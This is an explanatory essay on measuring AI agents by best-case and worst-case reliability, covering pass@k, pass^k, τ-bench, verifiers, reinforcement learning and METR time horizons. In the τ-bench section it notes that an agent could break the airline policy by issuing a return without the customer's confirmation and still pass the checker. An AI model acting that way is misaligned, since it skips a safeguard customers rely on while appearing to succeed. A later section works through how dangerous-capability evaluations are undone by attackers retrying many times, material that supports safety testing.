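# Should AI progress be judged by worst-case reliability or best-case demonstrations?

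## How the same attempts yield a best-case and a worst-case score

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Language models choose their output partly at random, so an agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. People who want to know what AI can now do tend to point to the success, since repairing a program even once shows that an agent has the ability. Those who have to rely on the agent point to the failure, because a booking agent that works three times in four is of little use to an airline. Both groups may be looking at the same attempts, and part of their disagreement about the pace of AI progress comes from how they combine those attempts into a score.

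Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. All three scores are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

### From writing code to serving customers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made pass@k a standard score. Chen and colleagues credit the metric to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Their test had 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right outputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples each, at least one sample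 passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system in which an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples. This is fairly realistic for a programmer with a good test suite, because the tests can reject failures automatically. The best temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, also depends on which score researchers use. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied samples are more likely to include a correct one.

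Customer service has no such filter. When a customer wants to change a flight, the company cannot hold eight conversations, issue eight sets of refunds and keep the best. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and were concerned with consistency across millions of conversations. In *τ-bench*, they reversed the metric for this setting and proposed pass^k.

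### Computing both scores from one set of attempts

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b of a items, and it is zero when b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts all groups of k attempts, C(n−c, k) counts the groups containing only failures, and C(c, k) counts the groups containing only successes. The evaluator computes the estimate for each task and averages the results.

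If six of ten attempts succeed and k is 2, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Six pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%. Fifteen pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Squaring the observed success rate would instead give 36% for pass^2. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this method overestimates pass^2 on average because it amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same success can be counted twice.

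When k equals n, the formulas simplify to counting tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them on every run, on some runs or on none. Pass^n is the share of tasks the agent solves on every run. Pass@n also includes the tasks it solves on only some runs.

Two hypothetical agents both score 60% on pass@1 over ten tasks. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four.

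| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also argue that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their consistency measure is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. Agent A scores 0.04 and Agent B scores 1.

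Which agent is better depends on the job. A programmer with a trustworthy test suite would want Agent A, which will eventually solve nearly everything. A help desk would probably want Agent B, because Agent A could fail on any kind of request, whereas a short trial of Agent B would show the manager which four kinds to send to human staff.

The example also shows that raising the average score to the power k does not always give pass^k. For Agent A, 0.6 to the eighth power gives the right answer, 1.7%, but for Agent B the same calculation is more than 58 percentage points too low. It works only when every task has the same odds of success, and the true pass^k is higher whenever the odds vary. The calculation does give the chance of satisfying all eight customers if their requests are drawn independently and at random from the ten, which is 1.7% for both agents. Pass^k measures repeated success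 on one task, so even a high value does not guarantee that an agent will complete a series of different tasks without failing.

### τ-bench and its faulty tasks

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around two invented businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model, a version of GPT-4, plays the customer, following instructions the agent never sees. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

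When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. For Mei Davis, the only permitted database change is the return of the bottle, and the replies must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The rest of the conversation may vary. The request and the starting database stay the same across trials while the wording on both sides changes, so pass^k can detect an agent that sometimes fails because of how something is phrased. However, a pass doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

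In 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts and 35% of airline attempts, an average of under 50%. Its pass^8 in retail was under 25%. If every retail task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o came much closer to 25%, so there was a group of retail tasks that it solved nearly every time. Less than a year later, Sierra reported that the best models were passing 80% of single attempts in retail.

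Some of the failures came from errors in the benchmark. In *SABER*, work done at Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand. They found answer keys that violated the benchmark's own policy, such as one that required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight when the customer had neither changed nor cancelled the booking. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions to be under-specified. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. They estimated that such problems capped airline scores at roughly 70% and retail scores at around 92%. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on the corrected ones.

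Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks and a best accuracy of 58.8%. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks gives a best accuracy of 83.1%.

Besides lowering scores, the two main kinds of fault distort measured reliability in opposite ways. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the policy fails every time, which counts as perfectly repeatable behaviour under a consistency measure such as the one from Rabanser and colleagues. An ambiguous instruction produces inconsistency that has little to do with the agent. If an agent picks either credit card with equal probability, its pass@8 on that task is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%, although both choices are reasonable. Yao and colleagues tried to remove ambiguity by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspecting those with zero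 or low success rates, but that check could easily miss an ambiguous task with a success rate near 50%.

### Thinkingbox: the evidence from 2026

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, first posted August 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a newer benchmark that gives a better picture of current agents. It has 507 tasks in five business domains: retail, hospitality, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and at a consultancy. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, and a program checks the final state of the database, rejecting missing, wrong and extra changes. Thirty tasks also set specific requirements for the agent's final message. Li and colleagues tested 18 models, each with 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 attempts per model.

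| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved 20 times in 20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real examples of Agent B and Agent A, respectively. Their pass@1 scores differ by less than one percentage point. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, the best result of any model, while GPT-6 Astra never solved 147. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3, and it ranks second on pass^20 despite ranking fifth on pass@1. A buyer comparing average scores would see almost no difference between the two models, and one comparing best-case results would choose the less consistent model.

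Claude Opus 5 leads on both pass@1 and pass^20. If it had the same independent 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, matching its average, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. In fact, it succeeded on all twenty attempts at 47.5% of the tasks. The popular calculation in which a fairly good agent becomes almost useless after twenty repetitions is therefore badly wrong for this model. On another 160 tasks, Claude Opus 5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a user could not have been sure in advance of getting a good run.

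Li and colleagues say they estimated the pass^20 column by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives partial credit for tasks with a failure or two. Counting only tasks solved on all 20 attempts lowers Kimi-K3's score from 17.6% to 13.4% (68 of 507) and leaves Claude Opus 5's at the published 47.5%. The order of the four models is the same either way.

Training can change one of these scores much more than the other. Li and colleagues raised the pass@1 of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 51.7% to 60.8% by training it further on similar tasks that were not in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu then compared the two versions. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20, while the estimates of pass^k rose more noticeably. The training had mostly made the model steadier on tasks it could already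 solve, so measuring only best-case success would have missed most of the improvement.

These results may not fully carry over to real offices, because the tasks are synthetic and the simulated users are cooperative and do not change their minds. Some of the inconsistency may also come from outside the agent. Li and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts, so a single error prevents an agent from succeeding in all twenty attempts. Their automatic audit flagged 6.3% of the simulated users' follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled.

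### Attempts, tasks and error bars

An evaluator who runs each task once can estimate only pass@1, because a single result does not show whether the agent would do the same again. Repeated attempts help, but even twenty successes in twenty attempts do not prove that the agent always succeeds at a task, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% would succeed in all twenty more than a third of the time.

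More attempts at the same tasks also do little to show how the agent would fare on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in an average score. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average is

(variance of the true success rates between tasks) / M + (average variance of a single attempt) / (N × M)

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding attempts shrinks only the right-hand one. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average is 0.073. An analyst who treated the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would get 0.025 and claim almost three times the precision the data support. Even a very large number of tasks will not help if their mix does not match the work in question.

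Li and colleagues calculate their error bars by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 results for each task together. On pass@1, the 95% interval is 62.8% to 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.2% to 68.5% for GPT-5.4, so there is little reason to rank one above the other. On pass^20, the intervals are 43.2% to 51.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 26.7% to 34.5% for GPT-5.4, a gap far too wide to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are too close on pass^20 to rank.

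Pass^k measures how consistently an agent succeeds in ordinary trials, but it doesn't measure how bad a failure is. An agent that forgets to close a support ticket gets a zero for the attempt, and so does an agent that cancels the wrong customer's insurance.

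## When one success among many attempts is good evidence

Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but a company using it would still have to know which attempt to keep. Researchers call whatever makes that decision a verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. In best-of-n, a system makes n attempts and submits the one the verifier selects, so its results depend on the verifier as well as the model.

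### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With a perfect verifier, this model would be about as useful as one that succeeds 95% of the time, except that it would need up to 300 attempts per problem. But suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, 3 of the 300 answers will be right and 297 will be wrong. The verifier will accept all 3 right answers and about 15 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the answers it accepts will be right.

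Further attempts don't fix this, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then yields an accepted right answer with probability a = τp, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted answers from N attempts, it submits a right one with probability

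(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example above:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 16.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 16.8% |

The same verifier would work well for a model that succeeds half the time, because 95% of the accepted answers would be right. To reach 95% with a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the verifier could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same problem in training data. When human experts re-marked answers that a verifier had accepted, a larger share were wrong on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

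Many commonly used verifiers are far too lenient to confirm rare successes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At those rates and a 1% success rate, only about 2.5% of accepted answers would be right. Another model in the survey accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, so about 23% of the answers it accepted would be right. When successes are rare, a strict verifier is usually better than a lenient one, because rejecting a right answer only means that more attempts are needed. The 2.0% figure may be too low, though, because it comes from wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting right ones.

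Adding judges may not help much either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would often accept a wrong answer too.

### Repeated sampling and the Princeton reply

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did much to popularize repeated sampling with *Large Language Monkeys*. They tested it on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs from GitHub. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, or 250 for the software bugs, and measured coverage, also called pass@k.

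An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But no model in another family, Pythia, solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

Coverage often rose along a smooth curve, which Brown and colleagues approximated as

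coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. (a is negative, so that coverage stays below 100%.) A curve like this lets a developer estimate what more attempts would buy. The average success rate alone is no better a guide to coverage than it is to pass^k. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, which would suggest 96% coverage after ten attempts. Iyengar found that the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

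Brown and colleagues also showed that the value of repeated attempts depends on the verifier. On the same mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they had to choose one answer without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The software result had a better verifier because the benchmark supplied its own tests, but a developer with a newly reported bug would often have no test for the fix.

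In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) challenged the idea that weak models could catch up with strong ones by retrying. They used two programming benchmarks that each have a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. They let models retry until a program passed the basic tests, then ran the thorough tests on it. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the basic tests but fail the thorough ones. The paper's main argument is that if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's program that has passed the basic tests, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. Several of the models they tested could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

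They then gave each working program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the basic tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. Harder problems take more attempts and also produce more false positives. For weak models and high penalties, the best number of attempts could be zero.

This is strong evidence about programs with thin test suites, but it gives little reason to doubt repeated sampling when the verifier is nearly perfect. Iyengar's newer analysis supports the ceiling and also shows that tests accept a larger share of incorrect programs when stronger models write them. That is still compatible with the Princeton result, since stronger models write fewer incorrect programs.

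In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues in the Princeton group also showed that simple strategies such as retrying could match elaborate coding agents for much less money, and they recommended plotting accuracy against cost. Brown and colleagues' prices show why this is useful. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But at the same DeepSeek price per attempt, the 250 attempts per bug behind the 56% score would have cost about $540, more than ten times as much as the Claude run.

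Milletarì and Kundu also recommend reporting retries, tool calls and the amount of text an agent generates, since an agent that eventually succeeds may have used a lot of time and computing power.

### AI-written proofs

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check at every step. The AI-written mathematics of autumn 2026 is therefore the strongest case for judging progress by its best results.

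On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. It is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Over ordinary numbers, VP ≠ VNP means that no efficient method can compute the permanent of a large matrix using only additions and multiplications. The determinant, whose formula differs only in its plus and minus signs, is easy to compute. Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long, with a Lean version of about 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, took a different route and came with 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026).

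Lean can't check whether the formal theorem and its definitions express the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. People have to check that, but they can do so by reading far fewer than 73,000 lines. Once the statement is right, the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. A model also couldn't plausibly guess a proof of this length, as it might guess a numerical answer.

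The number of attempts does matter for predicting what the model will do next. That number doesn't seem to be public for the VP ≠ VNP proofs. OpenAI gave more information about the large collection of results it released on October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but a group may cover several problems or only part of one. OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. However, one agent can try and abandon many ideas after a single prompt.

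OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took far more computing. The company used roughly 10,000 agents and put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It had started only a week earlier, when it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize problems it believed were still open.

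Even without a full count of problems and attempts, a reader can conclude that these systems can prove major open theorems with the computing the laboratories gave them. Two laboratories also proved VP ≠ VNP by different routes on the same day, which makes a fluke less likely. But a reader can't work out how often the models would succeed on another famous problem, or how much computing each success takes once the failures are included. Both could be worked out from a list of the problems tried and the computing used on each.

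### Headline scores and product demonstrations

Laboratories have also used extra attempts to raise benchmark scores. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024), OpenAI reported three results for its new reasoning model o1 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI compared the 93% result with the scores of students, who each had one attempt, and wrote that it would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country.

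OpenAI published all three numbers, so careful readers could see the difference. The comparison would have been fairer if OpenAI had put the 74% score beside the students' scores and stated what the 1,000 attempts cost. The higher score still showed what a customer with a large budget and the same scoring model might get.

A product demonstration can hide much more. Google made its video *Hands-on with Gemini* (December 2023) by giving the model still images and written prompts, but the video appeared to show the model chatting aloud with a person about live video of drawings and objects. The video's description mentioned that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and a separate blog post gave examples of the prompts, but many viewers probably saw neither. A fair video would have shown the actual prompts and waiting times on screen, along with the number of attempts behind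 each clip. Even then, it would have been evidence only about a few chosen examples.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Rare successes are also central to a dispute over how models improve. Developers train most reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each training problem, an automatic checker marks them, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers agree that this often raises pass@1, but disagree about whether it lets a model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

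*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models more efficient but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

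The base models might have been guessing, since the checker tests only the final answer. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) still thought that lucky answers explained much of the effect. They proposed a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. However, they relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, with some manual checks, and such judges make mistakes. Yue and colleagues' check avoided this weakness but covered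 only a few dozen problems.

The amount of training may matter too. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that much longer reinforcement learning produces strategies that base models do not find even when sampled extensively. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests this is because trained models often stay close to the base model at first, and longer training lets them move away from it on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

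Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RLVR has trouble with the hardest problems. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. In their tests on five models, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. When they showed the models worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability before applying reinforcement learning, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. Much of the new ability probably came from the worked solutions, so this result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had also found that learning from a stronger model can add ability.

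The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities looks stronger for agents, though the evidence is still thin. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions using a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base model. It solved five questions that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model did solve, a difference that could easily be chance. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 more than half the time.

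Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew, even though their individual steps were no better on average. In a programming task, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the situations compared. That rose to 67.3% after the researchers deliberately inserted an error, so much of the benefit seems to come from recovering after mistakes. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's individual steps, but whole sequences of those steps were much more typical of the trained model.

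That finding helps to explain why both sides can be partly right. A base model that takes the right step half the time would get through 20 steps without an error about once in a million attempts. Training that makes each step more reliable would only make an existing success more frequent, but nobody could have used the ability before. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability would solve everything with unlimited attempts. An ability can therefore be called new only relative to a stated number of attempts. At a few hundred attempts, ordinary RLVR on mathematics seems mostly to make existing successes more frequent, while longer training, worked solutions and tool use can sometimes add more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

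### Why risk assessors look for the best case

People who assess whether a model could help with a serious crime have good reason to look for the best performance they can get from it. A criminal may retry as often as they like, and one success may be enough. Someone trying to break into a computer may also be able to tell easily when an attack works, because it gives them access. If a model finds a working attack on 1% of attempts, its average score looks harmless, but 300 independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

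The same arithmetic limits what a safety test can rule out. If assessors fail in all 300 attempts, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. They can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand, which would give someone who made 3,000 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Better prompts or tools might also raise the rate, so assessors need to try those as well as make more attempts.

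This reasoning is weaker when failure has consequences. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attack has a 10% chance of alerting the victim, who then shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before being caught is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success and no second chances, works only 12% of the time. Rare successes are also harder to identify when checking an answer takes months of laboratory work.

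For plans like these, assessors need to know how a model performs when it can't undo its mistakes. A test that allows many turns can mislead them. Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents' advantage over the base model shrank when they had fewer turns, and on some tasks the base model did better. They warn that this is especially concerning for irreversible actions, such as database changes or financial transactions. An assessor could simulate irreversible mistakes by ending the test at the first serious error, and report that result beside the best score with unlimited retries.

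## How the required success rate changes the measured pace of progress

The scores described so far measure how often an agent succeeds at a fixed set of tasks. A time horizon instead fixes the success rate, usually at 50% or 80%, and measures how long a task an agent can complete at that rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

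### From timed humans to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If it has no reliable times for a task, it estimates the length. It runs the model about six times on each task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite grew in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which take people eight hours or more.

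METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so with β = 1 the horizon is a quarter of h. A lower β flattens the curve and widens the gap, and with β = 0.6 the 80% horizon is about a tenth of h.

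The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are self-contained, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

### A stricter threshold as a delay

Suppose h doubles every d months and β stays the same. The 80% horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it doubles just as fast and reaches any given length a fixed number of months later:

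delay = d × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so the delay is 7.2 months, compared with 14 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper. With β = 1, a 90% threshold would be reached 11 months after the 50% threshold and a 99% threshold about two years after it, although no current benchmark can measure a 99% horizon.

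If the ratio is constant, someone who requires 80% success and someone who accepts 50% will disagree about what AI can do today but should agree about how fast it is improving. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are "very similar" and expects the trends at higher thresholds to follow them.

### Do the two trends really match?

| Model | METR's task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
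| GPT-5 (August 2025) | original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | enlarged | about 12 h | just over 1 h | about 10 |

The choice of threshold can make a large difference to measured progress over a few months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly moved from GPT-5's 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but fell slightly short of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 80%. These models are no longer the strongest. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks.

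Over many years a change like this makes little difference. From GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 50% horizon doubled about 14.4 times. If the ratio between the horizons had grown from five to ten over that period, the 80% horizon would have doubled 13.4 times, about 7% fewer. So METR's statement is reasonable for the long-run trend, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether reliability improved in the last six months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the recent acceleration, interprets the 80% results as stagnation after GPT-4, then a fast rise, then a return to the earlier slope.

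The 80% horizon is also a weaker measurement than it appears on the chart. METR acknowledges that it isn't independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve may flatten and lower the 80% horizon, even though the model has become no worse at any task. METR originally included the 80% figure as little more than a robustness check.

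Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve too. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, so the ratio between them fell from about ten to about four. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Leaving out public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

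METR also checked how well each kind of curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The kind that predicted best used the same steepness, β, for every model. With a shared β, the ratio between the two horizons is constant, so both must grow at the same rate. This result supports treating a stricter threshold as a delay, but mainly because the data are too noisy to estimate a separate β for each model.

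*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a harsher criticism, estimating that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and the hard ones pull down its average success rate. A model can therefore reach 80% on a task of typical difficulty while averaging less than 80% over all tasks of that length. Using a statistical model from educational testing, the essay puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at less than one minute, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported.

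METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes the hard tasks, since they fit it to every run, and the essayist accepted that METR does not calculate the horizon for a typical task. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones. The difference may come from tasks for which METR had only estimated how long people take. By the statistician's count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. Credible estimates range from a tenth of METR's figure to double it, so a particular model's 80% horizon is too uncertain to carry much weight.

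The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's more skilled testers may have taken the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

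### What a 50% success rate consists of

An agent with a two-hour horizon averages about 50% success on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With k equal to the number of runs, its pass@k (the share of these tasks it solved at least once) was therefore about 67%, and its pass^k (the share it solved every time) was about 33%.

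*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives similar figures for harder work. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Those four were at least seven times as long as its 80% horizon. A company could already delegate long tasks to the model if it knew which kinds the model could do reliably, but the model would often fail at tasks chosen by length alone.

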